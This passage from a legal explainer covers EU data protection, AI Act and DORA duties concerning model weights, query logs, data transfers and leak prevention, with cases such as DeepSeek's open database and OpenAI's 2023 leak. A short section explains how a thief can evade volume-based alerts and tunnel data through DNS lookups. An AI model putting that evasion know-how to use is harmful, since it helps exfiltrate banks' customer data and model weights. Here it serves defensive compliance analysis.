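Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much that record can increase the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0, the record would have no influence, and the model could learn nothing. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. In practice, the developer limits how far each training example can move the weights at every step and then adds random noise.

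The guarantee limits what a thief can learn from stolen weights. If he initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain record was in the training data, the table shows the maximum probability he could assign to this after seeing the weights, ignoring δ.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Confidence after starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
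| 8 | 2,981 times | 96.8% |

A regulator therefore cannot assess a company's claim that it used differential privacy until the company gives the value of ε. At ε = 8, the mathematical guarantee is very weak, although real attacks are usually much less successful than the theoretical limit allows.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy (ε of at most 2). Google's researchers detected no memorisation when they prompted it with 50 tokens from training passages. Google says the model performed only about as well as models from some five years earlier that were trained without differential privacy.

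The guarantee also applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, whereas the GDPR protects people. If ten passages mention the same man, their combined limit is ε = 20, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 485 million. The Board lists differential privacy among the techniques that authorities should look for, but treats no single technique as conclusive. There is a good case that a model like VaultGemma is anonymous for people who appear once in the training data, and a weaker case for those who appear often.

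### A model that is anonymous only while it is guarded

Under the EDPB's test, authorities may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, because fewer people have the means to attack the internal model. This distinction seems sensible, but it leads to a circular argument. A company can argue that its model is anonymous because its security stops anyone from extracting personal data from the weights, and that the GDPR, including its duty to secure the weights, therefore does not apply. If the company then relaxes its security and someone steals the weights, the thief holds personal data that, by this argument, the company had no duty to protect.

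Companies can find some support for this argument in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from people affected. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* explains that the Court held such data are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person". It depends on whether the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that that law's definition of personal data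 is identical to the GDPR's.

A developer that relies on this ruling is probably wrong to compare itself to Deloitte, which never had the key. The company that trained a model has full access to the weights, often still has the training data, and can run any extraction attack. Security measures against outsiders do not reduce the company's own means of identifying people. A bank that receives the weights from a vendor, without the training data, is closer to Deloitte's position. But if the model readily outputs a customer's name and address, the bank can identify that customer without a key.

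Tech Policy Press' *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* emphasises another part of the ruling. Information that is not personal for its holder can become personal when the holder discloses it to someone who can identify people, and it is then indirectly personal for the holder too. Theft differs from ordinary disclosure because the company did not choose the recipient.

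The EDPB tells authorities to consider "unintended third parties" who could reasonably gain access, unintended disclosure of the model, and direct access to it. The company could also argue that a thief's abilities should not count, because stealing weights is a crime. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court treated a means of identification as not reasonably likely if the law prohibits it. But the GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data against criminals, so it would be strange to ignore what criminals could do when deciding whether data is personal.

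The best way to avoid this circularity is to include the possibility of theft in the anonymity assessment from the start. A company must ask how likely a theft is and what the thief could then extract. If the combined likelihood of theft and extraction is low only because of the company's security, that security is part of the evidence for anonymity, and the claim to anonymity fails if the company weakens its security. A leading AI developer, whose weights are an obvious target, can hardly call theft unlikely, but a small firm with an obscure internal model has a better argument. A model trained with strong differential privacy avoids the problem because the guarantee holds even if an attacker has the weights.

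No court has yet decided the point. Until one does, a company that relies on its security measures to claim that its model weights are anonymous would be wise to protect them as if they were personal data, since it has to maintain those measures either way.

### What Article 32 requires

If weights are personal data, Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to protect them with technical and organisational measures "appropriate to the risk". When choosing these measures, they may take account of the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purpose of the processing. The article mentions encryption, the ability to maintain confidentiality, and regular testing of the measures. The measures must protect against unauthorised access as well as disclosure, whether by outside hackers or employees.

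As under the AI Act, the security required depends on the risk to people, not the model's market value. Article 32 probably requires stronger security for the clinic's table of 5,000 patients than for a frontier model, because much of what the model has memorised about individuals came from public web pages, which a thief could read without stealing anything. The frontier model would need stronger security if the developer had fine-tuned it on private conversations, or if the weights still held pages that had since been taken down at people's request.

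Unauthorised access to personal data is not enough by itself to show that security measures were inappropriate. A court has to examine the measures and the risks they were meant to address. The Court of Justice held this in December 2023 in case C-340/21, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*. In 2019, hackers had taken data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it online. One woman sued for about €510, saying she feared that someone would misuse her data.

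The same judgment requires the controller to prove that the measures were appropriate. It also allows fear of misuse to count as damage, if the claimant shows that the fear is well founded. The first ruling matters more for a company that has lost its weights. If the company assumed that its model was anonymous and never assessed the risk, it will have little evidence to give the court. Unlike the Bulgarian taxpayers, the claimant must also show that the weights contained information about her, and the company may be the only party able to check.

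### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have changed the definition of personal data. Information would not have been personal data for a company that lacked the means to identify anyone from it, even if a later recipient might have those means. Tech Policy Press objects that the proposal adopted the first half of *EDPS v SRB* and left out the second. The proposal would have made the circular argument about guarded weights much stronger, because a company could have pointed out that a thief is at most a later recipient.

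The member states rejected the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data, which the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had jointly opposed. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds provisions on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, or similar techniques). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) nevertheless expects the new provisions to make AI training easier.

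The Council would also make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interest". *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, calls this "digital expropriation" and says that the provision, now Article 88bis, requires no material safeguards. The provision covers whether companies may use the data, not whether the resulting weights are personal data. But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May working draft since replaced by the October text, assumed in its recitals that some weights are, referring to personal data "retained" in AI models and sensitive data "memorised" in them. Where erasing the sensitive data would mean re-engineering the model, the draft expected companies to protect the data from disclosure to third parties. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's, and similar wording in the final law would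 give regulators a much firmer basis for requiring companies to secure weights.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only then. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting that position, has said that the reform should not amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The Council also opposes amending it, so the current definition will probably survive, and companies will have to keep applying the Board's test to each model.

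## What the law requires of stored prompts and answers

A model's query logs almost always contain personal data, because most entries point to an account, but it is often unclear whether its weights do. The GDPR limits how much personal data an organisation may store and for how long. For high-risk systems, however, the AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months.

### What a query log contains

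The AI Act does not use the term "query log". According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. An event is something that happened in the system, such as when it produced a credit score or an employee overrode one. A query log mainly records prompts and answers. Most companies store both together, so it helps to separate the fields. The last column below gives the better reading of Article 12 for a system that assesses borrowers.

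| Field | Example | Needed in the AI Act's event log? |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | 14:02:07, session 88213 | Yes |
| Account and network address | Customer 40117, an internet address | A code for the customer is usually enough |
| Model version | Version 3.1 | Yes |
| Prompt | "I earn €2,400 a month. Can I borrow €15,000?" | Disputed |
| Answer | "You are unlikely to qualify." | Disputed |
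| Documents and tools used | The customer's last three bank statements | A reference to them, if they affected the result |
| Errors and human decisions | An employee overrode the result | Yes |

### Whether Article 12 requires the full conversation

Article 12(2) defines the required events by their purpose and does not mention prompts or answers. The log must help people identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

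*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists minimum log contents for only one type of system. A remote biometric identification system, such as one that searches for faces in a crowd, must record the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data that led to a match. The legislators did not require even this system to record every input, which is the best argument against interpreting the general rule as a duty to store all prompts.

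The purposes in Article 12(2) support a broader reading. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, says that logging individual predictions makes it possible to find the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. A list of times and model versions will not reveal, for example, that a credit assistant treats applicants with foreign names worse.

The provider therefore has to record enough to reconstruct a result that might harm someone. For a conventional credit scorer, that means a few dozen input values and the score. For a chatbot, it means the parts of the conversation that affected the credit assessment, but probably not a customer's question about branch opening hours.

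A complete transcript of prompts and answers can still be inadequate as an event log under Article 12 of the AI Act. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures come from how people and AI systems work together, for instance when nobody knows who was supposed to check a result. A record of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors would not show such failures. A company can therefore store more personal data than the GDPR allows and still lack the facts that Article 12 is meant to preserve.

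Technical standards may eventually settle which log fields are necessary. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage. The international draft also covers security and privacy, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). Article 12 of the AI Act does not mention keeping logs secret.

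### The duties to keep logs

Article 12 concerns what a system can record. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. All three articles start to apply with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

The duty covers only logs under the company's control. If a bank uses a vendor's credit scorer and the logs stay on the vendor's servers, the vendor must keep them, but the bank must keep any copy it downloads. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, financial institutions keep these logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, which may require them to keep the logs for longer.

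Under Article 12 of the Delegated Regulation that supplements DORA, a financial firm must log events related to access, system changes, capacity, operations and network traffic. These logs show who opened a file of customer chats but not what the customers wrote. The firm must protect the logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access. It must also be able to detect when logging has failed, because an intruder who switched off the log could otherwise work undetected.

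The Delegated Regulation sets no minimum period for keeping logs. The firm decides how long to keep them, considering its security objectives, the reason for recording the event and the results of its risk assessment. In the recitals, the European Commission says that the GDPR applies in full and that firms should collect only the personal data they need to detect incidents, so a bank can't use DORA to justify keeping every customer conversation indefinitely.

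The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 12 for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable ones to keep track of serious incidents, which is difficult without records, but it doesn't prescribe a log or a retention period. The Act therefore sets no minimum storage period for an ordinary consumer chatbot, though the GDPR limits how long personal data can be kept. Some business customers pay for a service that never logs their prompts or the answers, which OpenAI offers under "zero data retention" agreements. A bank that builds a high-risk system on such a service has to create the Article 12 log itself.

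### The duties to limit and delete them

Article 5 of the GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs the data for that purpose. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. The organisation must therefore be able to justify each field it stores and how long it keeps it, and the possibility that the data will be useful later is not a sufficient reason.

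The six-month minimum seems to conflict with these rules, and the AI Act's attempt to resolve the conflict is circular because each law appears to make an exception for the other. Under Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act, the minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. But under Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure does not apply where EU or national law requires an organisation to process the data.

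The minimum retention period should prevail for the fields that Article 12 requires. The GDPR sets no shorter period for AI logs, so it does not really "provide otherwise", and it expressly allows organisations to keep data to meet legal obligations. A national law that set a specific period of, say, three months for a certain kind of record would provide otherwise. The minimum does not cover fields that Article 12 does not require, so a company that adds customers' full conversations to its event log for convenience needs a separate justification for keeping them.

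After six months, the company has to justify keeping the data any longer. A lender might have good reason to keep coded records of its decisions, because a pattern of discrimination may take more than six months to appear. It would find it much harder to justify keeping the customers' names as well.

### Why a useful log is also a target

Deleting logs every night leaves little for a thief to steal, but it makes it hard for a company to find out what a thief did. Logs can reveal a hijacked account or an attempt to copy a model through its answers, and after a leak they show whose data got out. But every extra month of storage adds to what an intruder can take. In its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI warned that keeping deleted chats for longer would create new risks of a breach, The Decoder reported.

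The GDPR's duty to secure personal data applies to the whole store of prompts and answers. The four common ways to reduce the danger all make attacks harder to detect.

**Short retention** of logs limits how much a thief can take from them, but it makes slow attacks harder to detect. If someone sends 1,000 suspicious queries a day for 300 days, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days can never see more than a tenth of the queries together. Keeping daily totals for each account after deleting the text partly solves this, since a steady 1,000 queries a day is suspicious regardless of their content.

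**Pseudonymisation** replaces the account number with a code. If the code stays the same, an analyst can still see that one customer sent 5,000 nearly identical prompts. If the company changes the codes every month to protect privacy better, the same campaign looks like the work of several customers. Replacing the account number also leaves personal details in the prompt itself, such as the writer's name and address. Software can remove these details, but it will miss some and may delete the odd strings of characters that would have revealed an attack.

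If the encryption keys are stored on another system, a stolen database of encrypted conversations is unreadable without them. Monitoring software must then either examine each prompt before it is encrypted or have access to the key. If it has access to the key, an intruder will try to take it over. Using a different key for each month also lets the company erase one month's conversations at a time by destroying that month's key. BaFin suggests this method, called cryptographic wiping, for retired models.

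Restricting access to the logs reduces the number of employees who could leak them or have their passwords stolen by someone who would. It also reduces the number who might notice something unusual, and it can delay an investigation. If only three people can open the logs and all of them are asleep, an investigation that should begin at 2 a.m. has to wait until 9 a.m.

### DeepSeek's open database

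In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz examined the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes, they found a database that anyone could read and control without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, including readable chats, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and API keys (the passwords that programs use to connect to a service). DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

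Many of the million log entries came from DeepSeek's own software, so the total is not a count of conversations, and Wiz did not say how many users were affected. If any of the chats came from people in the EU, the duty to secure personal data applies to them, and leaving the database without a password was a very clear failure to meet it.

Shorter retention would hardly have helped, because the entries went back only to 6 January and even a strict 30-day limit would not have removed any. Encryption with a separate key would have protected the chats. The API keys should not have been in the log, since anyone who copied one could have used it until DeepSeek cancelled it.

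### OpenAI's leak of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats in their own history. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, users may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

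The cause was a bug in open-source software that fetched users' information from a cache. Different users' requests shared connections. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next person to use it could receive that reply instead of their own. A change OpenAI made that morning sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

No retention limit would have prevented this leak, because users want ChatGPT to keep their chat history. The issue is whether a provider keeps one customer's records separate from another's. Logs were also useful here. OpenAI searched its own to check that messages were reaching only the right users, and combined several data sources to work out whom to notify.

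Italy's data protection authority later fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) attributes only €320,000 of this, about 2%, to the leak, although many reports connected the fine with it. That part was for failing to notify the Italian authority, not for poor security. The authority considered the violation minor because the leak potentially affected only 440 people in Italy, OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly, and the company had told the Irish authority within three days. Another €9 million was for poor privacy information, missing age checks, and training on personal data without showing a legal basis. The remaining €5.68 million was for failing to run a public information campaign as ordered.

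OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has temporarily removed from its website. When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one country, that country's authority normally leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, more than eight months before the Italian decision, so the court held that Italy should have passed the case to Ireland. It did not examine OpenAI's other objections. The case therefore does not establish how securely a provider must store chats, and the €15 million fine is a poor guide to the likely fine for leaking chat titles.

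### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. On 13 May 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against the company ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

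The order covered free and paying consumers, small-team accounts, and most companies that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover large-business or university accounts. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that customers with zero-retention agreements were also unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI stored the chats separately and said only a small, audited legal and security team could open them.

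For European users, the order raised questions under the GDPR's storage limits and right to erasure. The exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member state law, so a New York court order does not qualify. OpenAI had a better argument under the exception for data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. But it would have struggled to show that a copyright case required keeping the deleted chats of millions of people who had never asked about a newspaper.

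No European court had to decide, because the parties reached an agreement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep new chats on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. It must still keep new records from accounts linked to about 90 listed websites wherever the user is, including in those places, and at least two of the sites have Spanish addresses.

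The publishers also sought a sample of the chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million but then objected to handing those over. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the 20 million were randomly selected from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025), OpenAI argued that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did.

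The judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample after removing identifying details. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she relied on that removal, a protective order and a rule that only lawyers could see the data. She also noted that 20 million logs was a small fraction of the "tens of billions" of consumer logs that OpenAI retains. A company that keeps that many conversations has to protect them from hackers and may also have to hand them over to an opponent in a lawsuit.

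### A bank's credit assistant

Suppose a bank builds a chatbot that answers questions about loans and assesses individual applicants, and puts it into service in 2028. The chatbot is a high-risk system, and the bank is both its provider and its deployer. The chatbot handles 10,000 queries a day, of which 2,000 contribute to a credit assessment and 8,000 are general questions, such as when the next instalment is due.

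Over six months, or 183 days, the bank accumulates 1.83 million pairs of prompts and answers. At four kilobytes a pair, the text totals about 7.3 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about a minute over a fast connection. The bank can reduce this danger by storing less text.

| Record | Number held once deletion is under way | When the bank may delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Event record for every query: time, customer code, model version, result | 1.83 million | After six months, unless financial law requires longer |
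| Full text of queries used in credit assessments | 366,000 | After six months, unless credit law or a dispute requires longer |
| Full text of general questions | 240,000, if the bank deletes them after 30 days | As soon as the bank no longer needs it |
| Record of which employees opened the texts | Depends on use | After a period the bank sets under DORA |

With this schedule, the bank holds 606,000 conversations at any time, a third of what it would hold if it kept everything for six months. It should keep the record of employees' access for longer than the texts themselves. If customers' messages appear online in the autumn, the bank will want to know who opened them in the spring, even if it has since deleted its own copies.

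The bank must keep an event record from 10 January 2028 until at least 10 July. If the customer asks in February for everything to be erased, the bank should delete the text of her general questions unless it has a specific reason to keep them, but it can keep the event records and the text behind her credit assessment until July. If she then complains that the assistant discriminated against her, the bank can keep the relevant records until the dispute ends, but her complaint would not justify keeping everyone else's records.

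The 30-day limit depends on the narrower reading of Article 12. If a supervisor decided that the event log must include every prompt and answer, the bank would have to keep all 1.83 million pairs for six months, and it could not recover those it had already deleted. The bank should therefore record why the general questions are irrelevant to the system's risks before it deletes any.

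## Which outward flows of data are allowed, and on what terms

When a bank's credit assistant runs on another company's servers, every prompt leaves the bank. Engineers call this egress, but EU law has no such category. Depending on who sends the data, who receives it and where, the flow can be a disclosure to a processor, a transfer to a third country, an outsourced service, exfiltration, or several of these at once.

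### Four legal notions behind one word

A bank that hires a company to handle customers' data on its behalf discloses the data to a processor. Article 28 of the GDPR allows this if the processor offers sufficient guarantees of security and accepts a contract with certain terms. A bank in Munich needs such a contract even if its processor is also in Munich.

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to third countries (those outside the European Economic Area). The GDPR does not define a transfer, but the European Data Protection Board set three criteria in its *Guidelines 05/2021*, finalised in 2023: the exporter is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question; it discloses the data, or otherwise makes it available, to another controller or processor; and that recipient is in a third country.

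Articles 28 to 30 of DORA apply when a financial firm uses an outside supplier's ICT services, wherever the supplier is and even if its prompts to the supplier contain no personal data.

None of the three laws defines exfiltration. The GDPR treats the theft of personal data as a breach, and DORA treats theft as a cyber-attack. No contract can make theft lawful, so the legal question is whether the victim did enough to prevent it.

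Suppose a hacker in a third country copies the customer database of a bank that is subject to the GDPR. The hacker probably counts as a controller, since he decides what to do with the data. But the bank did not disclose the data or make it available to him, so the theft is a breach and not a transfer.

If the bank left the database open to the internet, it probably still did not transfer the data to a third country, though this is a little less clear because it arguably made the data available to everyone. In its 2003 *Lindqvist* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer who published details about her colleagues on a website had not made a transfer merely because people in third countries could read the page. She had published the details deliberately, and the case for treating careless exposure as a transfer is weaker.

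An employee who secretly sells the database to a foreign company uses it for her own purposes, so in the Board's view she becomes a controller herself. She is then responsible for the unlawful transfer, and the bank is responsible for its own security.

### A loan file sent to a US-hosted model

Suppose a loan officer pastes a customer's payslips, bank statements and letters into the bank's approved assistant and asks for a summary. The assistant sends these documents to a model that an American company runs in Virginia. This is a disclosure to a processor, a transfer to a third country and the use of an outside ICT service, so the bank must satisfy the rules for all three before the officer sends the prompt.

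Before the bank signs a contract, DORA requires it to decide whether the service supports a critical or important function, check that the supplier is suitable, and consider how easily it could replace the supplier. If the service supports such a function, the bank must also consider whether a supplier outside the EU complies with EU data protection rules, and how effectively the law is enforced in the supplier's country. The bank must enter the contract in a register and tell its supervisor in good time about any planned contract for a critical or important function.

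If officers can easily read the files themselves when the assistant is down, the bank can argue that the function is not critical. That argument gets weaker once the bank has cut staff and cannot process loans without the tool.

The table lists the main terms from Article 28 of the GDPR and Articles 28 and 30 of DORA.

| Term | GDPR, for any processor | DORA, for any ICT service | DORA, extra terms for critical or important functions |
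|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The supplier follows the bank's documented instructions and keeps the data secure | A full description of the service, data protection terms, and help after an incident at no cost or a pre-agreed cost | Precise performance targets, and participation in the bank's threat-led penetration tests |
| Location | Instructions must cover transfers to third countries | The countries or regions of processing and storage, with advance notice of any change | Nothing further |
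| Audit | The bank can obtain information and carry out audits | The supplier cooperates with the bank's supervisors | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisor |
| Subcontracting | The bank's prior written authorisation, with the same duties for the subcontractor | The bank's right to know whether the supplier may subcontract critical services | Further conditions in Delegated Regulation 2025/532 |
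| Exit | The supplier deletes or returns the data, as the bank chooses | Return of data in an accessible format, and rights to terminate | A transition period, and an exit plan that the bank has tested |

A supplier that also trains its own models on the loan file no longer acts only for the bank. Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats the supplier as a controller for that use, and the bank would then need a legal basis for giving the supplier the data. The contract should therefore rule out such training.

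"Unrestricted" audits are difficult when a supplier serves thousands of customers from the same machines, because an inspector for one bank might see another's data. In that case, DORA lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels", such as a report from an independent auditor. Subcontracting is also common, since many developers rent computers from cloud companies. In *Frontier AI and DORA*, the law firm Goodwin expects banks to ask developers about these dependencies and about how they pass contractual duties on to subcontractors.

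Leaving a supplier is harder if the bank has customised the model. If the supplier has trained an adapter on the bank's old loan files, the bank can argue that the adapter is its data and demand a copy, but the copy is useless without the supplier's underlying model. BaFin's guidance, as Mondaq summarises it, calls for contract terms on the portability of both models and data. EIOPA, the European insurance and pensions authority, suggests that firms consider the standard clauses for cloud contracts under the EU's Data Act, which cover portability and exit but were not written for DORA.

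Moving the model to Frankfurt does not necessarily avoid a transfer. If engineers at the supplier's American parent company can log in and read prompts, a company in a third country has access to the data. The bank therefore has to check who can access the servers as well as where they are.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework after Latombe

The simplest legal basis for sending the loan file to Virginia is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a third country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The July 2023 decision on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework covers only American companies that have certified that they follow the framework's rules, so the bank must check that the recipient is on the public list of certified companies.

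Philippe Latombe, a French politician, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision and lost on 3 September 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, reports that the General Court did not require intelligence agencies to get approval before collecting data in bulk, because the US Data Protection Review Court can review the collection afterwards. According to Clifford Chance (2025), the General Court also rejected arguments about automated decisions and data security, because foreign protection need not be identical to the EU's.

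Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, in case C-703/25 P (Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*). According to the EU's official notice, he wants the Court to annul the framework or send the case back. An appeal does not suspend the framework, so companies can rely on it unless the Court strikes it down.

They have some reason to worry. The European Court of Justice struck down both earlier frameworks, in 2015 and 2020, over American surveillance (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, calls the current one politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington. The General Court assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider President Trump's removal in January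 2025 of three members of an American privacy oversight board that the Commission had cited as a safeguard.

A bank can also use the Commission's standard contractual clauses, which bind the recipient to EU-style protections. But the bank must then make its own assessment of US law, and a judgment against US surveillance would weaken that assessment too. Encryption is little help because the model has to process the prompt in readable form. In its *Recommendations 01/2020*, the EDPB could not envisage an effective technical safeguard where a cloud provider needs readable data and its government has excessive powers to demand it. Confidential computing may now provide such a safeguard, if the supplier cannot see into the protected memory. Otherwise, the bank would need a model that it or a European supplier runs without access from abroad.

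### The same file through a private account

Suppose the approved assistant is down, and the loan officer pastes the file into her private chatbot account. The text may reach the same servers, but the bank has none of the terms in the table. The officer has accepted the supplier's consumer terms, which may allow training on what she types, and the supplier handles the file as a controller. The bank can't audit the supplier or set a deletion date, and it can't see the conversation without the officer's help.

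The bank remains responsible because the officer was doing its work. In April 2024, in case C-741/21 involving the German legal publisher juris, the Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid paying damages merely by blaming someone who acted under its authority. Article 32(4) of the GDPR also requires the bank to take steps to ensure that its staff use personal data only on its instructions.

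The disclosure is unauthorised whichever company provides the account, but whether the bank has made a transfer depends on which company it is. If it is an American company, the bank has made the file available, through its employee, to a controller in a third country without any safeguards. If it is the developer's Irish subsidiary, the bank has disclosed the file only to a company in Ireland, and the subsidiary is responsible for sending the data on.

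DORA's contract rules do not help much here, since the bank has no contract with the supplier. A supervisor would look instead at why the file could leave the bank's computers.

### The duties to prevent leakage

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 deals with leaks in three places. One is Article 11, on systems and devices, which requires a bank to have measures to ensure that staff install only authorised software and use only authorised systems and storage media for the bank's data. On a natural reading, this excludes private chatbot accounts. The bank must also take measures against "data loss and leakage", and may allow removable drives only where the remaining risk is within the limit it has set.

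Under Article 13, the bank must document all its network connections and data flows and secure the traffic between its internal networks and the internet. For systems that support critical functions, it must review its firewall rules at least every six months. A list of expected connections makes it much easier to notice when a training server connects to an unfamiliar address.

Article 14, on data in transit, requires the bank to "ensure" the prevention and detection of data leakages and the secure exchange of information with outsiders. Confidentiality agreements must cover the bank's own staff and those of third parties. The article bases these measures on the bank's data classification and risk assessment, so the better reading is that the bank must have suitable controls and make them work, even though "ensure" taken literally would make every leak a violation.

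These articles all cover more than personal data. They apply to model weights as well as to loan files, as long as the weights are among the bank's protected assets.

### What inspection tools can and cannot see

Many companies enforce such rules with data loss prevention software, which examines files and messages before they leave. The software is good at recognising structured information. For example, a European bank account number contains two check digits, and only about one random string in 97 passes the check, so a loan file full of account numbers is easy to spot.

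Model weights have no comparable pattern and look much like any compressed file to a filter. The software can compute a short fingerprint of the weights file and search outgoing traffic for a match. However, changing a single number in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Some tools fingerprint small pieces of the file instead, which catches partial copies but not encrypted ones.

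Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a tool at the edge of the network can normally detect only where data is going, when, and how much. A bank can install its own security certificate on employees' computers, which lets a gateway decrypt, inspect and re-encrypt the traffic. This would reveal, for example, a customer's name in a chatbot prompt. The gateway can't inspect traffic from applications that accept only their own certificates, or read a file that someone encrypted before sending. It also becomes an attractive target, because everyone's traffic is readable there. Software on an employee's computer can check text before it is encrypted, but neither method can stop the employee from photographing the screen with a phone.

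Alerts based on volume miss small transfers. The table assumes that an alert goes off at 100 megabytes a day and that the thief stays just below that limit.

| What leaves | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One scanned loan file | 5 megabytes | Less than a day |
| The bank's fraud-detection model | 50 megabytes | Less than a day |
| Six months of the credit assistant's prompts and answers | 7.3 gigabytes | About 73 days |
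| Weights of a frontier model | 2 terabytes | About 55 years |

A patient thief can also hide data in the lookups that computers make to find websites. Stealing the fraud model this way would take 500,000 lookups at roughly 100 bytes each. The theft would show up in a tool that counts lookups but not in one that counts only megabytes.

Stricter rules produce more false alarms. If 10,000 employees each send 100 messages or files a day, a tool that wrongly flags one in a thousand generates 1,000 false alerts a day, and an alert about a real leak may go unread among them.

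Blocking connections by default is usually a better way to protect model weights than inspecting them. A server that stores a model needs to contact only a few known addresses, so the bank can block all the others. It cannot do this for a loan officer who needs email and the web, which is why monitoring applies mostly to people rather than servers.

### How far a bank may monitor its employees

Monitoring can expose private messages, and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence at work. In the leading case, *Bărbulescu v Romania*, a company told a sales engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. For about a week in July 2007, it recorded his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and then dismissed him for using the account privately.

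The European Court of Human Rights ruled in September 2017, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had not properly protected an employee whose company had monitored him. They had not established whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. Courts must also consider the employer's reasons, the consequences for the employee, and the safeguards. The company's ban on private use did not decide the case, because an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

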